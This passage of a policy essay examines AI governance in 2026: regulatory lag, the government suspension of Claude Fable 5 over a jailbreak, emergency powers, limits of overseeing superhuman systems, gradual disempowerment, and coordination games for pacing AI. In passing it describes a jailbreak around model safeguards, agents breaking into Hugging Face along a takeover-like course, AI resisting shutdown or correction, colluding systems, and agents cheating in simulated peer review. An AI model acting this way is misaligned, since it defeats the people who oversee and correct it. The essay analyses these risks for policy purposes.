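of attempts. After 4.5 doublings its horizon is about 90 hours and it succeeds in 69%. The success rate has risen less than eightfold. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts already had an 85% chance of at least one success at the start, so for that attacker most of the danger existed before Illinois passed its law.

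Risk also depends on who can use the model, how much damage a successful attack would do and how well the target can defend itself. If hospitals used the better models to fix their software before it was attacked, the risk could even fall. The factor of 23 is more useful as a measure of how outdated lawmakers' picture of AI may be when their law takes effect.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

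Governments can act much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a related but more restricted model, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick told Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

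The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of those powers for such a purpose. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone within hours.

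According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government's own testers, at CAISI, had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have examined the model a few days before the shutdown and that its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president. On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a less established source than the others.

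The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Other customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days without it and reports new safeguards and changes to access. It is hard to tell how much those safeguards contributed to the reversal, because the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had also been pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

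Time horizons that double every four months grow by only about 11% in 19 days, so the government easily kept pace. But it used a power meant for something else. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users would have kept the model, including any American criminals who knew the jailbreak. The order also cut off some of Anthropic's staff, who may have been among the people best able to fix the problem. And a shutdown works only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. If Anthropic had published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone could have run the model on their own hardware, and the letter would have changed little.

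### Ways to shorten the delay

The delay before a rule has any effect has three stages: officials notice a problem, they decide what to do, and developers and auditors put the decision into practice. The 18 months in Illinois cover only the last stage. In the Fable case, all three stages together took about three days. Reforms that shorten one stage may not shorten the others.

Legislators can save time by delegating the details of a law to officials, as the AI Act does for its compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 during those three to six months, not counting the time needed to draft the change.

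Delegation moves important choices from elected politicians to people whom voters cannot remove. It also gives developers more influence, because officials who write technical rules need technical advice, and developers employ most of the experts. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a company can challenge a rule that rests on a vague delegation and delay it for years. Congress could avoid some of these challenges by stating exactly which numbers and definitions the agency may change.

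Standing powers to demand information help officials notice problems sooner. If developers have to report incidents and dangerous test results as they occur, a regulator doesn't have to wait for a scandal or a whistleblower before asking questions. Companies can comply without delaying a product, so this is probably the least burdensome of the reforms. But the government would then hold a collection of the industry's most valuable secrets, which foreign spies would try to steal. A centre with $10 million a year could also easily receive more material than its staff could understand, and a company might later defend itself by pointing out that it had reported the danger and heard nothing.

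Of these powers, emergency authority shortens decisions the most and is the easiest to misuse. If a suspension costs customers $500 million and officials see a 5% chance that it prevents a disaster, the disaster would have to do more than $10 billion of damage to justify the suspension. At a 0.5% chance, the figure rises to $100 billion. The right decision can therefore depend on whether the chance is 5% or 0.5%, and officials in a hurry may not have the evidence to tell. An official who fears blame for a disaster more than for a lost product will suspend too often, while one who relies on the industry's support may not suspend at all.

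A law written for AI could reduce these risks. It could require the government to give the company its evidence within two or three days and publish its reasons soon afterwards, without the dangerous technical details. It could also require technical staff outside the political leadership to state in writing whether the evidence supports the order. In June, that would have forced the Commerce Department either to use CAISI's findings or to explain why it had ignored them.

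Expiry clauses limit the damage from a mistake. If an emergency order lapsed after 30 days unless officials justified it again, they would have to look at new evidence, and a company would not need allies in the White House to get its product back on the market. The same clause in a statute makes legislators reconsider rules that technology has made outdated. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry clauses can also favour regulated companies, which can delay expensive changes in the hope that a rule will expire. These companies need only block a rule's renewal, which is often easier than getting a law repealed. A rule that guards against a growing danger might then expire when people need it most.

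### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock combine several of these ideas in a programme for governments that don't yet know what to regulate. Under it, governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now while building the ability to impose them competently later. The programme includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, secure channels for sharing information with allies, definitions that regulators can update, government testing of models before release, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft.

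The case for building competent institutions now rests on five assumptions. Transformative AI may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military uses. And competent institutions take a long time to build. The last assumption is why governments shouldn't wait. If an agency needs two years to recruit and train its staff, AI time horizons that double every four months will grow 64-fold before it is ready. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree that governments should start hiring now.

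Winter and Bullock say that the programme would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is believable for hiring experts or protecting whistleblowers, but less so for testing before release, which they would make partly mandatory. A four-week government test would delay every release by four weeks, a serious burden for a company that releases a new model every few months. They also argue that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. But it is hard to know in advance which measures improve the odds, since a broad emergency power might improve them under one government and worsen them under the next.

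The programme also postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to impose limits. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence before building capacity will probably be too late, yet they would impose limits only once regulation is clearly needed. That evidence could also come too late. Preparation would still be a large gain, because a government that had decided to act could do so within weeks instead of years. But it might not decide in time, particularly if each new model brought large profits and only ambiguous signs of danger.

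The American centre shows that technical expertise can have little effect when nobody is required to use it. Before the Fable suspension, the centre already had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, but it played only a peripheral part in the decision. More staff would not have changed that. Bullock told Transformer that a larger budget would let the centre do work similar to what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

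The British MPs' proposal deals with this more directly, because ministers would define unacceptable risks in advance and a regulator would have the power to enforce the limits. Officials could then prepare an order before they needed it, and companies would know which findings could stop a release. Ministers would have to revise the definitions as AI improved, at least once a year on current trends, and Parliament would have to check that they had not quietly relaxed them for a company about to release a profitable model.

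## Whether people can govern systems more capable than themselves

### The assumption of comparable minds

A regulator can have legal powers, a large budget and fast procedures and still be unable to govern an AI system if nobody on its staff can judge the system's decisions. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has no answer to this problem because it has never needed one. Theories of government assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

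John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow the reasons for its use and could reasonably accept them. Philip Pettit argued that people are free only if they can contest the decisions of those with power over them, so they must be able to recognise an arbitrary decision. Joseph Raz asked for less, accepting an authority whose reasoning people cannot follow as long as obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they must still be able to assess its record.

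Rost mainly considers an AI that governs people, whereas today's safeguards mostly concern people who supervise an AI. The argument applies to both, because in each case people have to judge a system more capable than they are.

### Six tests of an institution

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research and first applies them to existing institutions, where experts are only somewhat more capable than their overseers. The last column of the table shows what Rost thinks a superintelligent authority would need in order to pass them.

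| Test | Question | Existing institution | What an ASI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | New political theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Technical progress |
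| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | European Commission | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutional design |

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and its developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let its score determine a sentence. That compromise works because a judge can still form an independent view of the defendant. It would achieve little if the program were so much better than any judge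 that disagreeing with it was almost always a mistake.

Oversight works better for central banks. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint a new one. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee.

Legal limits on power have often needed outside support. Rome gave a dictator full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the emergency in 16 days and resigned, but he lived among people who would have punished him for staying. In the EU, national parliaments can make the European Commission review a proposed law by submitting objections representing a third of their votes within eight weeks. They first did this in 2012, when 12 parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The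 Commission could legally have continued but withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among the member states' governments.

### A superintelligent authority with limits

Rost then imagines an ASI with a narrow public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits it to that task, and human institutions keep control of everything else. They can override, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its authority ends unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

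Even this authority fails four of the six tests for reasons that better technology would not remove. On legitimacy, Rost separates two problems that people often confuse. A system is opaque if nobody has the tools to read its reasoning, a problem researchers may solve. Its reasoning is incomprehensible if people could read every step and still not follow it, as can happen with an advanced proof. An ASI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of the advantage that made it worth appointing.

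People could judge a more capable system by its results, as Raz suggests. But the system would change the world in which they measure those results, and it might understand the measures better than they do. If it reported that its work had caused a fall in treaty violations, they would need an independent estimate of what would have happened without it. They would also need someone who could tell whether the number of violations was a good measure.

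The separate checks used on a central bank would also weaken together if overseers could no longer tell whether an AI system was performing well. Demanding documents, questioning the system and penalising it all depend on that judgement.

The limits on the system's task might not hold either, and every step that expands it could be lawful and popular. A legislature that is pleased with the system's work may give it more to do. In a crisis, the system may exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because it succeeded. Many problems also overlap, so a system that monitors treaties on AI chips could plausibly claim a role in trade and energy policy.

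Corrigibility is harder to classify. A system that could resist correction might accept it because it wants to, but making it want to requires solving alignment. It might instead have a design that prevents resistance however capable it becomes, but nobody has demonstrated one. Rost leaves open the possibility that an ASI would itself choose to accept correction to keep people's trust. People could welcome that decision but hardly rely on it, since the system might later reverse it.

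Rost anticipates the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject government by an ASI, and replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That reply is reasonable, but the argument is circular elsewhere. Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so it is true by definition that the mechanisms fail under a radical gap. Rost does not show how capable a system has to be before the mechanisms fail, and the answer probably varies between fields. A system might be far better than any human at designing chips and still be easy to oversee when it manages hospital waiting lists, because patients know how long they waited.

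### How courts, legislatures and boards oversee specialists

People already oversee specialists without matching their expertise. Few judges could analyse a DNA sample, and few members of a defence committee could design a submarine. But overseers can ask a specialist's peers to assess the work, as when a hospital board that cannot judge a surgeon's technique asks another surgeon. Once an AI system outperforms every human expert, the only peers available to assess its work are other AI systems.

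Overseers also fail when the gap in capability is small. The chairman of Enron's audit committee was a retired professor of accounting, and the board still approved partnerships that helped hide the company's debts before it collapsed in 2001.

Courts rely on adversarial procedure, in which each side's experts look for errors in the other's case. It works only if the experts have similar ability and want different outcomes. Debate between AI systems uses the same idea, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake or cooperate. Adversarial procedure should keep working longest for questions about conduct. A jury that cannot understand an operation can still decide whether the surgeon was drunk, and a court could decide whether an AI system had used an account without permission.

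Dividing powers depends less on understanding the systems. If a bank has one employee enter large payments and another approve them, it does not need to know in advance which of them might be dishonest. Similarly, a laboratory could let one AI system order materials and another run the equipment, and leave the power supply to people. Rost suggests that several systems with different goals could check one another, which would at least avoid a single point of failure. The division fails if the systems collude, or if the human part becomes a formality, as it would for someone who has to approve a thousand requests a day.

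Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without knowing how to run the company. They only have to be unhappy with the results and have a replacement. Dismissal therefore depends less on understanding than any other tool of governance, but it may fail if whoever is being dismissed has enough power to resist. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, because AI systems could have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. Christiano thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, differing mainly in that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

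Even a perfectly obedient system can become hard to remove. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within hours of the American government's order, three days after its release. If the model had been scheduling surgery and balancing the electricity grid for five years, carrying out the same order might have killed patients, and the obvious replacement might have been a closely related model with the same fault. Operators could make sure they can still remove a system by working without it one day a month, much as hospitals rehearse power cuts. The system would be out of use about 3% of the time, and companies would be tempted to skip the practice after a few years without trouble.

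### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if no AI system resists being removed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but they have more influence when voters and consumers can also stop working.

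Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. AI then cuts total wages by 80%, and new taxes on AI companies make up the difference. Wages now provide a tenth of the revenue, so a general strike that would once have cost the government half its income costs it 10%. A threat by AI companies to leave the country has become far more serious. The government may still hold elections and pay generous benefits, but it has less to lose by ignoring the people who receive them.

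This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. A company replaces its accountants, a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and readers come to prefer AI-written articles. Each choice saves money or improves a service. Kulveit and colleagues add that changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

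Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks which still require people become bottlenecks as AI takes over the rest, and that this increases the pressure to automate them too. Human oversight would come under the same pressure. If an AI system finishes a design in one hour and a person takes 48 hours to approve it, the approval takes up 98% of the total time. A manager trying to save time will look first at the approval, even if it is the only thing that keeps the design safe.

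*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government might lose the ability to challenge AI recommendations. AI systems that select news to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems, so ministries move their analysts from prevention to emergencies until nobody is left who could question what an AI recommends. The AI systems keep pursuing whatever values people gave them at the start. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have a formal right to contest decisions and officials must give some weight to long-term problems. These figures depend on assumptions built into the model, so they are very weak evidence of when a real government would reach that point.

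Sahoo's remedies are more useful than the dates. Governments could protect the budgets of agencies that work on prevention, so that a crisis cannot drain them. They could also reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even when AI would decide faster, because people lose the ability to govern if they stop practising it.

People might keep their influence even without economic value. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. These examples suggest that well-established political rights can outlast economic leverage. But pensioners live among relatives who work, and Norway still depends on its workers for most services. There is no example yet of a country where almost nobody's work is needed.

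Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that this will happen. In the version of *AI as Normal Technology* on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that controlling AI will make up a growing part of most jobs. If so, institutions would still need people. Companies will pay for human control without being told to if it makes their product better, but if it only protects the public, they will drop it unless the law requires it.

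### AI referees and whistleblowers

AI systems may help monitor other AI systems, but their reports are useful only if they reach someone who is able and obliged to act on them. In a mathematics conference simulated by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), the agents that objected to cheating had no way to penalise it. Human institutions have the same problem when an inspector can write reports but cannot close a factory.

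The penalty also has to be likely enough to matter. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) sets up a simulated conference of 50 language-model agents that both write papers and review their rivals' work. In some versions, a reviewer can mark a rival's paper two levels too low or give an ally's paper the top score. Each dishonest score has a 1% chance of an audit, and the punishment is suspension for two rounds. The agents learn that the game continues after each round with a probability of 90%. If a suspended agent gets no papers accepted, the expected cost of a dishonest score is

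0.01 × (0.9 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.017 rounds

An agent that cares only about its own acceptances should therefore cheat whenever doing so gains it more than 1.7% of what a round is normally worth. To deter cheating that gains 10%, the organisers would have to audit about 6% of dishonest scores. They could instead lengthen the suspension, but a very long one would do great harm whenever an audit was wrong.

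Agents that can punish others directly might abuse the power. Five allied reviewers could accuse a rival together and get it suspended. A safer system would let any agent freeze a suspicious result and call in a person or a separate program to decide the penalty. At the mathematics conference, an outsider could have judged the case just by comparing the original problem with the trivial one the cheat had substituted for it.

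Even honest referees can mislead one another. Abedini and colleagues (2026) warn of persuasion cascades, in which each agent that accepts a claim goes on to persuade others. Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of contacts matters. If each persuaded agent persuades r others on average, and r is less than 1, a claim that starts with one agent eventually reaches

1 / (1 − r)

agents. At r = 0.6 that is 2.5 agents, and at r = 0.9 it is 10. Above 1, the claim can spread through most of the group. Halving the number of agents that each one can talk to might reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6 and stop the cascade. But it would also stop a true warning from spreading, so whistleblowers need a direct line to someone outside the group. And if 100 agents agree after a discussion, they may provide little more evidence than the one that spoke first. An organiser who wants 100 opinions should collect them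 before the agents confer.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026, people at several AI companies argued publicly about whether the industry was planning to put AI in charge, which critics call "handoverism". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers by their research spending, spoke at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture, gives Ball's personal views. It describes an imagined company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Managers who stay involved only slow this company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. Ball's argument closely resembles the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument, and he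 objects that much of the industry accepts this future without saying so.

Ball believes that people built civilisation and should keep running it, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, reports that he would avoid building the most problematic systems, restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. Keeping decisions away from machines does not ensure that the public makes them, and the article argues that Ball's approach would create a monopoly that probably included OpenAI.

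Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view they associated with Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it absurd to attribute that view to him, in a reply quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it decides faster or better than democracy, but that even if this were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same applies to government by AI.

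Amodei often welcomes automation of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he distinguishes these from governing. He is more cautious about AI that builds AI, and does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He also warns that people may be unable to trust an AI's work on alignment. The distinction between tasks and governing will be hard to maintain, because a system given the task of allocating a hospital's budget, for example, also decides which patients wait.

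Jan Leike also rejects the silent consensus, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Boaz Barak expects the current path to end in a rapid loss of control. He wants to use AI monitors to keep people in control, and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says he knows no good way to set one. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also thinks avoiding a handover would require the whole industry to change course.

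Since so many leading figures oppose a handover, the dispute is mainly about whether their plans would lead to one anyway. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations that hand more of themselves over to AI have tended to succeed, whatever their original goals. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. A participant in the discussion *ai 161 part 2 every debate on ai* doubts that people should still set economic policy once superintelligence exists. The participant can imagine a good future in which one superintelligence enforces firm boundaries and leaves people free within them, but would not really say those people are in control.

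People can hand control to AI systems by degrees. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum from treating AI systems as if they were plotting against their operators to deferring to them fully. The post discusses how to make deference safer, and mostly assumes that others have dealt with the risk of systems that secretly plot. That is a large assumption, but the spectrum is useful because it shifts the debate from AI systems' intentions to which decisions they may make and who can reverse them.

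Apollo Research, which also warns against a handoff, wants the government to require reports on how much of the AI research process companies have automated. Outsiders could then compare executives' promises with what their companies do. However, the amount of automation would not show who is in charge. A company could automate 99% of its experiments and still make every important decision itself, or automate half and approve whatever its AI recommends. The rate at which people reject those recommendations would reveal more. Since a low rate might mean that the recommendations are good, a company could occasionally insert a bad one and see whether anybody rejects it.

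## Voluntary coordination between rival companies and states

Axios reported in July 2026, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that leading AI developers increasingly agree progress may soon have to slow down, and that any developer slowing down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. Whether rivals could keep to a voluntary pacing agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it.

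### When racing is the best reply

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that a race to ASI need not be like this. In his example, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds ASI alone, 60% if its rival builds it, and 10% if both go slowly.

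Suppose two countries reason this way about each other. They cannot both be right that their own ASI would be safer, but each acts on its own belief. Each values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70, and extinction at 0. If both hold back, each can expect 0.9 × 70 = 63. If only one races, it can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 and its rival can expect 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both race and have an equal chance of winning, each can expect the average of 50 and 16, which is 33. Country A's payoff comes first in the table.

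| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B races, A should race too, because 33 is more than 16. But if B holds back, A also does best by holding back, because 63 is more than 50. Mutual restraint is therefore stable without any enforcement, though so is a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back when

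63p + 16(1 − p) > 50p + 33(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 57%. Carlsmith warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling here, because a country that expects its rival to race will race as well.

The game changes if both countries think ASI is less dangerous. Suppose each puts the risk at 20% for its own ASI and 30% for its rival's. Racing alone is then worth 80, being left behind is worth 28, and a race between the two is worth 54 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 63 to each. The change happens when a country puts the risk from its own ASI below 37%. Evidence of danger that both governments accepted could therefore encourage restraint more than a promise would. Carlsmith adds that a player who does not believe in the risk at all may race regardless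 and see no reason to want an agreement.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions that together make cooperation fail. First, several players choose independently. Second, each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and one player's advantage harms the others. Third, seeking an advantage leaves a player better off than restraint, whatever the others do. Fourth, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if all sought an advantage. Fifth, something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to monitor the players.

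Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions and that a solution has to break at least one. The conditions are a useful checklist, but this working paper does not settle which game the AI companies are playing, since Carlsmith disputes the condition that racing is always the better choice. Dasdan also classes bank runs as cases where withdrawing is always the best choice. In the standard economic model of a run, however, depositors do best to leave their money in the bank if everyone else does, which makes it closer to a stag hunt. Deposit insurance works by removing the reason to panic, and a reliable way to see that rivals were holding back might do the same for AI.

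### Detecting a defection

Monitoring can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries have promised to hold back and one secretly races. If its rival finds out in time, the rival races too, and the cheat gets 54 instead of 80. With a probability d of detection, cheating is worth

80(1 − d) + 54d

The expected value of cheating falls below 63, the value of keeping the promise, once the probability of detection, d, exceeds 65%. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect, but it has to detect cheating early. If a head start gives the cheat a 70% chance of winning the race that follows, it can expect 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 28 = 64.4 even when detection is certain. That is more than 63, so detection alone no longer deters it.

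In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either number, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both numbers, the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%. A leader that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead can be more careful than it would be without that knowledge,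 but three times out of four the lead is smaller than 0.5 and the leader is less careful.

The model suggests that inspectors should reveal whether a rival is keeping its promise, but as little as possible about how good its systems are. It does not show that inspections are harmful, because it contains no agreement to enforce. Public benchmark scores instead show every company how close its rivals are, but not whether any of them has kept a promise to pause.

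### What a moving frontier changes

If AI keeps improving after AGI, winning could be worth more, because the winner might use its systems to build better ones and stay ahead permanently. In the stag hunt, a country values a world it leads at 100. If that value rises above 126, racing alone beats mutual restraint and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Losing could also be worse. If the value of a world led by the rival falls from 40 to 10, A has to be 64% sure that B will hold back before holding back itself, up from 57%.

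Warnings would also be less useful, because a cheat could get much further ahead before inspectors confirmed a violation. Inspectors might need four months to do so. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute roughly doubles in that time. If automated research tripled the rate of growth, effective compute would increase tenfold in the same four months.

Rivals often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish a defection later. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, this works if there is always at least a 65% chance of another round. A player who believes the next round will decide the race permanently has no later punishment to fear.

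Growing capability could also make agreement easier. If more capable systems caused more alarming incidents, governments might come to believe that ASI was too dangerous to build alone, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. But as systems improve, there is less time left in which an agreement would still work.

### What rivals have agreed

By December 2026, companies and governments had made four notable attempts at coordination.

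| Attempt | Commitment | Who checks | Penalty | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | None; the signatories ask the US government to act | Nobody | None | More than 1,300 signatures, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators | Published criticism | Evaluators have access at Anthropic and narrower tasks at OpenAI |
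| White House Accord (September) | Six companies adopt internal controls and audits | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | None | First deadlines fall on 31 December and 31 January |
| US–China dialogue (September) | Talks, and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Nobody | None | The two presidents met again in November |

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of the leading companies. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

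The signatories made no promise to slow down, proposed no speed and set no date, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign the same text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found it hopeful that such a letter could get this much support. That support has some value in a stag hunt, where each player needs to believe that the others would hold back. But a company gives up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do with a valuable model ready to train.

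Amodei went further in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinate the industry's pace, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic took the first step without needing its rivals to agree, and OpenAI followed with narrower terms. Coordinating the pace requires rivals to agree on a limit. Pachocki proposed one in November, based on how well models predict text, but named no figure. Such an agreement could also break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting output, so companies might need a government's permission first.

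At the signing of the White House Accord, the vice president praised the US government's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

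Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for example to prevent them from hacking. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works, and an outside auditor does so independently. A committee of the company's board then reviews the results and makes sure managers fix any problems. There is no formal way to enforce the Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

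Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that standards for the audits still have to be developed, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are agreed.

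Companies might face an indirect penalty for breaking the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might be accused of such practices. But the Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so a signatory could keep every promise in it and still race its rivals. Each company's audit reports also go to its own board, so its rivals would not learn from them whether it was being careful.

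In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

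At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Because no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, neither side can hold the other to exact wording.

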